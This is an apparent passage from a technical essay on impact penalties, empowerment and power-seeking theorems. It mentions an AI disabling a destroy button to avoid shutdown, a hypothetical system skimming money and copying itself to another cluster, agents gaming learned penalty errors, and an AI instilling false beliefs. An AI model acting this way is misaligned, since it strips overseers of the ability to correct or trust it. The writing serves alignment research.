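so the reward already collected plus the discounted value of what remains stays the same on average, and exactly the same if nothing is random. At the dock, the factory robot's delivery value is 9. After it has wrecked the press it is in the bay with a value of 10, which is worth 9 counted from the dock. Likewise, an agent that will take over the world tomorrow already includes the takeover in its value today.

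Turner replied that the idealized proposal concerns power as people understand it, meaning opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. In that sense, an agent that earns a fortune gains power even if it foresaw all of the money. AUP still has to calculate a penalty with a formula, however, and Shah identified two ways in which that formula produces one.

The auxiliary rewards are useful because the agent isn't pursuing them, so their values can change even when its predictions are perfect. Shah considered them a good proxy for power that fails only in strange circumstances or when a strong optimizer works against it. The comparison with inaction also produces a penalty, because it measures the agent against a less capable version of itself that wastes one or more steps. Shah expected its results to depend heavily on the environment.

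The own-reward penalty drops the auxiliary rewards and relies only on the comparison. Shah thought this amounts to pursuing $R$, but not in the long term. He preferred simpler methods for that, such as satisficing, in which an agent stops looking for improvements once a plan is good enough. Designers must therefore choose between auxiliary values, which a helper can keep constant, and the agent's own value, which is a poor measure of power.

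### Errors in a learned penalty

So far, every attainable value has been exact. If the agent relies on a learned Q-function with error $e$, the measured change for one auxiliary reward is

$$\hat{x} = x + e(s,a) - e(s,\varnothing)$$

where $x$ is the true change. An agent that searches for a low penalty will favor plans whose errors happen to cancel the true change. Suppose 100 plans would each change the auxiliary value by 1, and the net errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. The lowest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations below zero on average, which is −1. The agent will therefore usually find a plan that looks almost free. With 10,000 plans, a standard deviation of 0.26 is enough. A network that is accurate enough for a weak agent could thus be too inaccurate for one that searches harder, even if its errors stay the same.

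The errors probably depend on power. SafeLife's auxiliary Q-network was frozen, so it never learned from states that only the restrained agent had reached. An agent that gains power often reaches states with options that the auxiliary agent never had, and the network has no data on what those options are worth. If the factory robot learned the code to the building next door, the network might assign this no more value than any other press of a keypad. Designers could keep training the network, but then the agent's behavior would determine what the network learns. The agent could keep its penalty low by never using a new ability to earn an auxiliary reward.

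In 2018, Turner considered how likely inaccurate models were to allow high impact. He leaned toward "not very likely", because an agent with a terrible model of the world would struggle to have a large impact unless its designers put it close to the means of doing so. That seems right for an agent that plans and computes its penalty with the same model. The argument is less reassuring for a SafeLife-style agent, which can understand its task very well while a separate network computes its penalty badly. *Towards a New Impact Measure* also leaves open how to approximate AUP while avoiding Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for when an agent optimizes it hard.

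*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a guarantee for learned objectives, which also covers agents that create other agents. If each objective has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ and planning is nearly optimal, the probability of violating any of the paper's safety criteria is bounded. But a mean can be small even when the error is large in a few states, and a strong optimizer may seek out those states. Overman and Bayati replace the fixed $\lambda$ with a weight that adjusts during use, which gives guarantees on how often violations occur. A higher weight helps when the measured change is too small, unless it is exactly zero, in which case no weight can deter the action.

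### The agent's power and everyone else's

Even a perfect estimate of the agent's own attainable values would not directly measure what happens to anyone else. Shah argued that a penalty on those values protects people only if it preserves their ability to pursue their own goals, which differ from the agent's, since otherwise nobody would need a penalty. The penalty might do this by keeping the agent's power low, so that people can pursue their goals about as well as they could without the agent. Shah thought that keeping the agent's power low would probably work. But he doubted that penalizing the agent's ability to pursue its own goal would keep its power low, unless the penalty were so strong that the agent did nothing.

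Krakovna's counterexample is an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most people without making the AI any better at designing viruses. The own-reward penalty would be zero for the pandemic but positive for reading a biology textbook.

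## Empowerment as a drive, a penalty and a way to help people

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine its future states or observations. It is older than AUP and formal power. Researchers have used it in opposite ways, as a reward for gaining control and as a penalty on having it. Since 2020, several groups have also built assistants that try to raise a person's empowerment. This work partly addresses the objection that a penalty on the agent's own abilities doesn't directly protect anyone else's.

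### Counting the states an agent can choose

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, introduced the measure in 2005 as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel. This channel runs from the agent's actions, through the environment, to what its sensors later pick up. Later work often uses states in place of sensor readings:

$$\mathrm{Emp}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s_n) = \max_{p(a)} \big[H(s_n) - H(s_n \mid a)\big]$$

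Here $a$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $s_n$ is the state the agent reaches by taking those actions from $s$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is over every way the agent could randomize its actions.

In a deterministic environment, the actions determine the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term reaches its maximum, $\log_2 k$, when all $k$ reachable states are equally likely.

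Suppose the factory robot is in the bay and the press works. In one step, it can stay, enter the aisle, go to the controls, or drive back to the dock and wreck the press. It can reach four states, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. If the press is already broken, the robot can still reach four states, so its one-step empowerment is the same. In three steps, the robot can reach all eight states of the factory if the press works (3 bits), but only four if it is broken (2 bits).

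Each broken vase likewise reduces the agent's empowerment by exactly one bit if the horizon is long enough, so the loss doesn't level off as it does under relative reachability with equal weights.

### A drive and a penalty

Klyubin and his co-authors wanted a general alternative to reward functions, which designers have to write and adjust case by case. They stated the resulting drive in the title of their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) recounts how later researchers developed ways to approximate empowerment in large, continuous environments and used the mutual information between actions and states as a reward for exploration.

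Such an agent's behavior depends on its horizon. A robot that maximizes one-step empowerment would drive from the dock straight through the press to the bay, because it can reach four states in one step from the bay but only three from the dock or the aisle, whether or not the press works. With a three-step horizon, it can reach all eight states from the dock, and wrecking the press would reduce its empowerment by one bit.

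In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing empowerment instead, so that agents would stay out of positions where they could easily cause side effects, even when those positions were convenient. One problem they saw was that an agent might destroy a vase just to remove its own option of breaking it later. The factory robot would likewise have an incentive to wreck the press, since doing so lowers its three-step empowerment.

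Empowerment also doesn't measure how much harm an agent can do. If a robot's only choice is whether to press a button that burns down the factory, its one-step empowerment is at most one bit. Conversely, Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent has maximum empowerment if someone nearby writes down everything it does, even if its actions have little other effect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggested minimizing only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment.

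Krakovna and colleagues considered using empowerment to preserve options. An agent that maximized it would avoid irreversible side effects, but it would also interfere in the Sushi gridworld. Penalizing only a fall in empowerment relative to a baseline would miss some damage. If the agent replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, which then breaks, its empowerment could stay the same because it can no longer reach some states but can now reach others, as with the earlier "swap" action.

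### Where empowerment and formal power disagree

For very patient agents that can reach any of $k$ end states with certainty, where those states have uniform random rewards, empowerment and formal power both rise with $k$, so they rank the agents in the same order. The two rankings can differ when agents differ in when or how reliably they can reach end states.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* objects that empowerment depends discontinuously on an arbitrary choice of horizon. In the earlier example, one path forks immediately into two rooms and the other leads through a hall to three. With a one-step horizon, empowerment is 1 bit at the start of the first path and 0 at the start of the second, where the hall is the only possible next state. With a two-step horizon, the second value jumps to 1.58 bits and the first stays at 1. Formal power also reverses its ranking of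 these paths, but its value changes gradually with $\gamma$. It is $1/2 + \gamma/4$ for the second path, which overtakes the first at $\gamma = 2/3$.

The two measures also treat chance differently. Suppose one agent can choose either of two rooms and is certain to reach it. A second agent has sixteen actions, each aimed at a different room, but each action succeeds only 30% of the time and otherwise leads to the same failure room.

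| Agent | Empowerment | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain rooms | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Sixteen uncertain rooms | $0.3 \times \log_2 16 = 1.2$ bits | $0.3 \times \tfrac{16}{17} + 0.7 \times \tfrac12 \approx 0.63$ |

The second agent has more empowerment but less formal power. Empowerment keeps growing as unreliable options are added, but a seventeenth room adds little to the formal power of an agent that usually fails to reach the first sixteen.

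### Raising a person's empowerment

*AvE* (2020), by Yuqing Du and colleagues, adds a person's estimated empowerment to an assistant's reward:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\cdot \mathrm{Emp}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

The states of the assistant and the person are $s_a$ and $s_h$. $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person is trying to do. The researchers could compute empowerment directly in simple environments, but used a proxy in their study with people.

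*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, uses effective empowerment, a quantity that is easier to learn. It is the mutual information between a person's actions under their actual policy and a later state, with no maximum over other policies, so it depends on what the person does as well as what they could do. If the current state fully determines what a person will do next, their effective empowerment is zero, however many options they have.

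Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment over a long horizon gives a lower bound on the squared average reward a person obtains. The proof treats people as optimizing a reward and assumes a uniform distribution over possible rewards. Like formal power, the guarantee is about an average over goals, so an assistant could raise that average and still make it harder for a particular person to get what they want.

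### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. When the next few lines are predictable, the programmer adds little information about the finished program by typing them. The assistant should therefore write those lines and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

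Their method, called Empower, cuts an existing program at a random point and asks a language model how likely the rest of the text is. It selects the longest continuation for which

$$-\log \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{program so far}) < \eta$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the model's estimated probability and $\eta$ is a threshold chosen by the researchers. They then train the assistant to produce that continuation and no more. The link to empowerment is that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the programmer's next action, and the negative log probability is a rough estimate of that entropy. Predictable text therefore has low empowerment, but unpredictable text need not have high empowerment. A variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to the program.

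The training data contained 4,138 programming problems, with solutions written by the language model Gemma-3-27B. In tests on 554 other problems, the same model played the programmer. Empower raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with a baseline with ordinary fine-tuning.

Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study in which 18 people used two assistants for 15 minutes each. The comparison assistant was the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

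| | Empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per participant | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

By these averages, participants accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. They may have preferred Empower mainly because it interrupted them less. The researchers did not measure whether participants had more control over their programs. The simulated results are better evidence that choosing where to stop is useful. Ellis and colleagues also warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent.

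### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's empowerment may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using 5×5 gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of assistant abilities. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment over three steps and another to infer and pursue the user's goal. They counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander had less effective empowerment with a trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

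| Assistant's abilities | Maximizing user empowerment | Inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always cause more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. They attribute the 96% to the goal-inferring assistant treating the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant has less reason to do this because its calculation of user empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

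In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so wouldn't help the user. That assistant left the bystander no worse off than if it had done nothing. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so the rates include failures to help as well as interference.

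Yang and colleagues argue that empowerment can register harm that reachability misses. A state may remain reachable only because someone else can bring it about, even though the bystander's actions no longer affect whether it happens. Their argument applies to relative reachability and AUP, which measure the agent's abilities, but a designer could also calculate reachability for the bystander alone.

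One remedy was to train assistants to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum weights both people equally, which is only one possible choice, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions each of them could take.

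### An objective for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective that covers all the people an AI affects. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a version of it largely from axioms. They define a goal as a set of acceptable states and a person's capability $C_g$ as the discounted probability of reaching goal $g$, given a model of how people behave. Person $h$ then has power

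$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits, which equals their empowerment. The exponent $\zeta$, which Heitzig and Potham suggest setting to 2, reduces the credit for unreliable options. If each room in the earlier example is a goal and delay doesn't matter, the two certain rooms give 1 bit. The sixteen uncertain rooms give $\log_2(16 \times 0.3^2 + 0.7^2) \approx 0.95$ bits, so this measure ranks the two cases in the same order as formal power does.

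Heitzig and Potham combine people's power at a given moment with a formula that favors those who have least:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

At $\xi = 3$, if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain for seven others who started with 1 bit each can make up for it. An assistant therefore has a strong reason not to help its user by trapping a bystander. The full objective also accounts for future power and uncertainty. The AI favors actions that score well but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, because its model may be wrong and the measure may leave out important kinds of power.

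The objective allows for human error, so it discourages the AI from offering too many choices. If a person makes random mistakes and a parameter $\beta_h$ sets their accuracy, the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this gives six options, from which the person would pick the intended one about 60% of the time. In another example, people make mistakes 10% of the time, and the AI asks for one confirmation before carrying out an order.

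Some of the other predictions are less reassuring. In a model where the AI has both a pause button and a destroy button, it usually keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end the help it gives people. Maximizing human power can therefore lead an AI to resist being destroyed. Heitzig and Potham also expect that an AI doing research could gain more power than the people it serves if they could not understand some of its findings. In some situations, an AI that maximizes human power might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, because those beliefs improve coordination. The 2026 paper gives mathematical examples but no experiments, and calls for independent researchers to look for failures.

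### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

Song and colleagues use effective empowerment to evaluate agents instead of training them. Their algorithm, EELMA, converts transcripts of an agent's observations and actions into numerical vectors. It then learns to distinguish the agent's actual later observations from observations in other transcripts. It uses two scoring functions, one based on the current observation and the agent's action, and the other on the observation alone. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action affects what happens later.

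In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, where empowerment can be calculated directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. Removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

Song and colleagues then tested four older models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. Estimated empowerment and task reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, but showed no clear relationship on the shopping site, where agents also had to reason about prices. Pooling all the sites gave a correlation of only 0.39. One model had high empowerment on the Reddit tasks but performed badly, partly because 40% of its runs left the test site for the real internet.

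On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, empowerment rose with model size and reward in the airline tasks. In the retail tasks, where every model succeeded less than 8% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment. They made many different invalid tool calls, and each kind of mistake produced a different error message. This resembles the 2016 objection about someone writing down an agent's actions, because the environment responded to each call without giving the agent useful control.

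The measure worked better for detecting a sudden gain in access. In a modified version of the shopping administration site, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page to log in. GPT-4o did so in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure reflects approximation error. The difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames, which give no new access without the right password.

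## Whether an agent that carries the estimate will seek power

AUP uses estimates of attainable value to hold an agent's power steady. If the agent came to prefer high values of the same estimates, it would have a reason to gain power whatever its task. The argument that this could happen needs four premises:

1. Training with the penalty produces a network that estimates general ability.
2. The acting policy can use that estimate, or it learns one of its own.
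3. Later training or an error makes a high estimate attractive to the agent.
4. Raising the estimate gives the agent real power.

If all four hold, the agent will seek power for its own sake, even on tasks that don't call for it.

### Does the penalty require an estimate of ability?

The penalty uses one Q-function per auxiliary reward. The average of these Q-functions measures general ability, though no single one does, and a program can calculate that average in a line or two of code. With the thirty random rewards used in the gridworld experiments, the first premise is fairly safe.

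In SafeLife, it is doubtful that an agent trying to raise the estimate would seek power, because the value of a single goal may be a poor guide to the value of other goals. The agent would pursue whatever the autoencoder's number happened to track, perhaps the amount of life on the screen.

A policy trained against the absolute-change penalty also doesn't need to represent whether its abilities went up or down. The factory robot, for example, gets the same penalty for disabling its off-switch as for shutting itself down. The policy may have to compute the direction of each change to get the size, but the training doesn't require it to keep the direction in a usable form. Training with a decrease-only or increase-only penalty does require this, because the penalty applies to only one direction.

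### Three places to keep the estimate

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues froze the auxiliary Q-network and trained a separate policy against it. After each step, the policy receives a single number, the task reward minus the penalty, and has no access to the network's outputs or internal features. Deleting the Q-network after training would therefore not change how the policy acts. The policy may have learned its own estimate, but it could also keep the penalty low by learning something narrower, such as leaving stable patterns alone. Without the network, however, nothing computes a penalty while the agent is in use, so the agent's caution depends entirely on what it learned in training.

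The gridworld agents in *Conservative Agency* kept their auxiliary Q-tables alongside the table they used to choose actions. In the model-free version, the auxiliary tables affect the policy only through the reward. The planning version uses them directly to calculate each plan's penalty before choosing a plan. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner reported that the learned Q-values consistently produced good behavior in planning agents, although the learning agent had interfered in the Sushi gridworld. One decision-maker can therefore use estimates that another has learned, and a planner with a different objective could use the same tables to look for power. Overman and Bayati keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the Q-values with arbitrary scores, so the penalty no longer necessarily relates to power.

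A third design would use one network whose internal features feed both the choice of actions and the auxiliary values. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning often share features because learning to predict extra quantities can help a network learn its task faster. The features that determine the agent's actions would then also contain information about its abilities, and later training might need only to change how the policy uses those features. Turner and colleagues' gridworld and SafeLife experiments did not use this design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* suggests a similar one, in which AUP's penalty is computed from a language model's internal representations.

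| | Separate frozen network | Values learned beside the policy | Shared internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built with an AUP penalty | Yes, in SafeLife | Yes, in gridworlds | Not in the gridworld or SafeLife experiments |
| Estimates general ability | Doubtful with one reward | Yes, with thirty random rewards in a tiny world | Depends on the auxiliary rewards |
| Policy can use the estimate | No, but it could learn its own | Yes, if it plans with the values | Yes |
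| What could make a high estimate attractive | Training a policy on the wrong objective | The same, or a changed weight in the planner | Further training of the same network |

Whether raising the estimate gives the agent real power depends less on where the estimate is than on how good it is.

### A reversed reward at OpenAI

A bug in a well-known experiment shows how an error can turn a training objective around. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how researchers trained a language model with 774 million parameters to continue text in a style that people had rated highly. The training objective had the form

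$$r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and KL measures how far the model's text strays from what the original model would have written. The KL penalty keeps the text natural while the model looks for higher reward.

While reorganizing the code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The resulting objective was equivalent to $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which trained the model to write natural language that people would rate as badly as possible. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the accompanying paper,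 describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". OpenAI suggested that a mechanism like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line would have let any rater halt the training.

The model stayed fluent because the bug left one part of the objective working. If a bug reversed only AUP's penalty, the task reward would still train a competent agent. Anyone watching would probably notice the odd behavior quickly, and the raters could have caught the problem in the same way if they had been able to stop the run.

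A learned evaluator's preferences can also reverse without a bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a reward model, a network that scores text for use in training, on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was harmful. All the pairs came from one domain, but the model's preferences reversed in seven others. Narrow fine-tuning of any kind moved the internal representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, and only fine-tuning on harmful data then moved the harmful ones to the side that received positive scores. The experiment did not involve power, and a reward model is not an estimate of attainable value. Still, the result suggests that a small amount of later training can reverse what a network favors far outside the training data, which makes the third premise more plausible for networks with shared features.

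### Reversing the penalty is not the same as seeking power

Reversing the sign of AUP's absolute-change penalty rewards change of any kind, including the loss of abilities. The earlier choice between doing nothing, breaking, acquiring and swapping shows the difference. With no task reward and a weight of 1, the four actions earn the following:

| Action | Reversed absolute-change penalty | Reversed decrease-only penalty | Reversed increase-only penalty | Signed mean |
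|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Acquire | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the signed mean, $G$, makes acquiring the single best action. An agent with the reversed absolute-change penalty swaps, which leaves its formal power unchanged. Reversing the decrease-only penalty rewards destruction. The increase-only penalty is more worrying because reversing it rewards every gain in ability. The reversal doesn't distinguish acquiring from swapping, however.

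The difference grows when the agent acts repeatedly. Here the factory robot gets no task reward and instead collects the sum of its absolute changes in attainable value at every step. Driving straight through the press earns 7.461 at once, and the robot can then earn 0.9 per step by driving back and forth, for a discounted total of 15.56. Shuttling between the dock and the aisle earns 1.629 per step, for a discounted total of 16.29. The robot therefore keeps shuttling and leaves the press alone. With a starting-state baseline, it would wreck the press, because it could then collect reward for the broken press at every later step.

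The signed mean gives no reward for fidgeting, because the gain on the way out cancels the loss on the way back. If doing nothing leaves the environment unchanged and nothing is random, the agent collects $\gamma$ times the change in mean attainable value at each step, and the discounted sum of these changes is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\bar V(s_{t+1})-\bar V(s_t)\big] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\bar V(s_t)\;-\;\bar V(s_0)$$

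The last term is fixed at the start, so the agent maximizes a weighted average of its future mean attainable value. It should go where that value is high and stay there. As long as the press works, the mean over the dock and stamping rewards is 8.645 at the dock, 8.55 in the aisle, 9 in the bay and 9.05 at the controls. The robot takes the aisle to the controls and never touches the press. An agent that maximized formal power would stop in the bay, which is one step from both rewards.

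Flipping the penalty's sign is thus not enough to make an AUP agent seek power. Someone would also have to remove the absolute value, or add a bonus for the mean. The decrease-only penalty already contains such a bonus, though never one large enough to outweigh the penalty, so a designer who starts from that version would have less to change.

### Could the agent raise the estimate without gaining power?

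An agent can sometimes raise an estimate of power without gaining anything that people would call power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a modified environment in which a large network of states, called Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave, and it only does something harmless there, like counting sheep.

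If every state has an independent uniform reward and the agent is very patient, a Dreamland of 1,000 states has a POWER of 1,000/1,001, while a room with two states has a POWER of 2/3. An agent that had to choose between them and wanted a high estimate would choose Dreamland and count sheep there forever. Auxiliary rewards that depend on objects would avoid this, because they would be the same in every sheep-counting state. The fourth premise becomes more plausible as the designers choose better auxiliary rewards.

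Errors in a learned Q-function have a similar effect. An estimate that is too poor to restrain an agent is often too poor to drive it toward power, because the agent will end up wherever the network overestimates its abilities. Continued learning could correct the estimate faster when it serves as a drive than when it serves as a penalty. An agent that seeks high estimates visits the states the network overrates and can discover that they offer little, while an agent that avoids changes may never try the abilities the network underrates.

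### How much the penalty adds to the risk

The worry applies to some extent to any measure, because an agent can raise or lower anything a designer can measure. A meter that helps a factory limit its emissions could also help someone maximize them. But some measures are more dangerous than others. An agent that accidentally maximized the number of green cells in SafeLife would do little harm outside the game, while one that maximized attainable values would become harder to correct, because avoiding shutdown raises nearly all of them.

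Another reply, that planning agents need estimates of attainable value with or without AUP, is only partly right. An agent with one goal needs values for that goal alone, so a planner that only delivers parts has no reason to estimate what else it could do in the factory. But a general-purpose agent that accepts new goals from its users needs some way to estimate how well it could pursue each of them from its current state. Averaging the output of a universal value function approximator over many goals gives the mean attainable value, even if training included no penalty.

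AUP therefore adds the most information about an agent's own abilities when the agent is narrow, and narrow agents usually have little power to gain. For a general-purpose agent, the extra hazard seems small unless the designers put the estimate directly into its objective.

### Turner's later view of reward

Turner has since rejected the assumption, behind both the safety claim and the worry, that an agent trained on a reward will have that reward as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), on TurnTrout, he argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value the reward signal as their primary aim. He says reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so a reward function doesn't automatically describe what the trained agent values. A later post on TurnTrout stresses that the claim is about motivation by the reward signal, and calls for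 more careful tests of an agent's primary motivations than reading its written reasoning.

For AUP, this means that a policy trained with the penalty doesn't necessarily aim for low impact. It has habits that kept the penalty low during training, and they may fail in unfamiliar situations. But the same reasoning also weakens the worry that an agent carrying the estimate will seek power. If a bug rewarded the factory robot for its mean attainable value, training would strengthen the habit of driving to the controls, and the robot might never come to seek high attainable values in general.

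This doesn't apply to a planning agent that calculates the penalty before each decision. The program itself maximizes the objective, so changing the objective changes the agent's behavior immediately. A planner with a reliable estimate would be the clearest case of an agent that seeks power for its own sake, and the easiest for designers to inspect.

Turner also uses his view of reward to argue for another route to intrinsic power-seeking, one that needs no estimate. On TurnTrout, he expects people to train AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably. Many of those tasks involve gaining power, for example by earning money or reserving computing time. He argues that training then reinforces the actions that gained power, and that the resulting circuits probably favor power for the AI itself as well as for the user. In a mild case, a system habitually reserves extra computing time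 "just in case" and skims a little money into its own wallet. In a dangerous one, it copies itself to another cluster and explains that this will serve the user better. Turner's summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, states the conclusion more cautiously, as a "decent chance".

On this account, AUP could still be useful. An absolute-change penalty lowers the reward for actions that gain power, so training would reinforce those actions less. A bonus for gains would make training reinforce them more. Neither effect requires the policy to have an internal estimate of its own abilities.

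The writer Gwern replied to Turner on the forum that he saw no difference between this drive and an ordinary instrumental one. He compared spare computing time to insurance, which is worth buying even though it usually goes unused. He added that every agent has some level at which it stops deliberating and acts, just as muscles contract when signaled. Turner had predicted that agents would be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions were already true of flexible agents that seek power only as a means.

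If Gwern is right, we can't use these predictions to distinguish the two kinds of drive. A better test might be to see what an agent does when power stops being useful. An agent that reserved computing time as insurance should release it once its work is finished, while an agent that values computing time for its own sake should try to keep it. Turner says outcome-based feedback may strengthen either motive, since both lead to the same actions during the task. He hopes instead for feedback that depends on the model's internal activations.

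### Power-seeking without an estimate

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), argue that agents can tend toward power without being optimal. They consider any decision-making procedure with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the reward function for a training run. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if one fixed rearrangement of the parameters turns every setting that favors $A$ into one that favors $B$. If $n$ different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then

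$$\#\{\theta' \text{ favoring } B\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' \text{ favoring } A\}$$

where $\theta'$ ranges over all rearrangements of any given $\theta$. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest reward in two of the six orders and survival is better in the other four, so $n$ is 2.

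Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea of retargetability to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items in a temple full of traps. A DQN agent never leaves the first room, whatever the rewards for items, so changing those rewards can't retarget it to other rooms. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. Its agent would stay in the first room if the key there were worth more than the sword, and leave if their values were swapped. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and therefore to produce stronger tendencies to seek power. They speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into advanced agents.

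In the formal definition, an agent seeks power when it moves to states with high average optimal value. It doesn't have to represent that average, and it could gain power simply because its task requires it. Whether the agent carries the estimate therefore seems to be a secondary concern.

A penalty on gains can weaken this tendency. Suppose an agent can stay in a room without penalty or leave for one of two others. The three outcomes again have rewards of 10, 5 and 0. Without a penalty, leaving is best under four of the six assignments. If leaving carries a weighted penalty of 6, it is best only under the two in which staying earns nothing. With a penalty above 10, it is never best, and the agent is no longer retargetable. With a bonus of 6 instead of a penalty, leaving would be best under all six assignments.

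### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the theorems give little support to fears of catastrophe. He separates three claims: that power may help with many goals, that many agents may pursue it, and that many may pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The theorems mostly concern the first two, while the case for existential risk needs the third. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other things.

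He also objects to counting rearranged reward functions, because an agent acts on the values it actually has. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two numbers were swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates more rearrangements that favor a crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

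If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. But if agents would treat Dreamland's many states as one, we can't predict much about what they will do by counting states, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown loses its basis.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, though what matters is what will happen given those people's choices. He says Turner and Tadepalli's speculation about internal goals needs its own argument. He also doubts that simple models of reinforcement learning describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity.

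His objection to counting seems sound unless someone shows that training is likely to produce the rearranged goals. Some of his evidence about real systems is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors in order to cure cancer quickly, and it refused on moral grounds. An answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence about how an agent will behave during a long task with tools.

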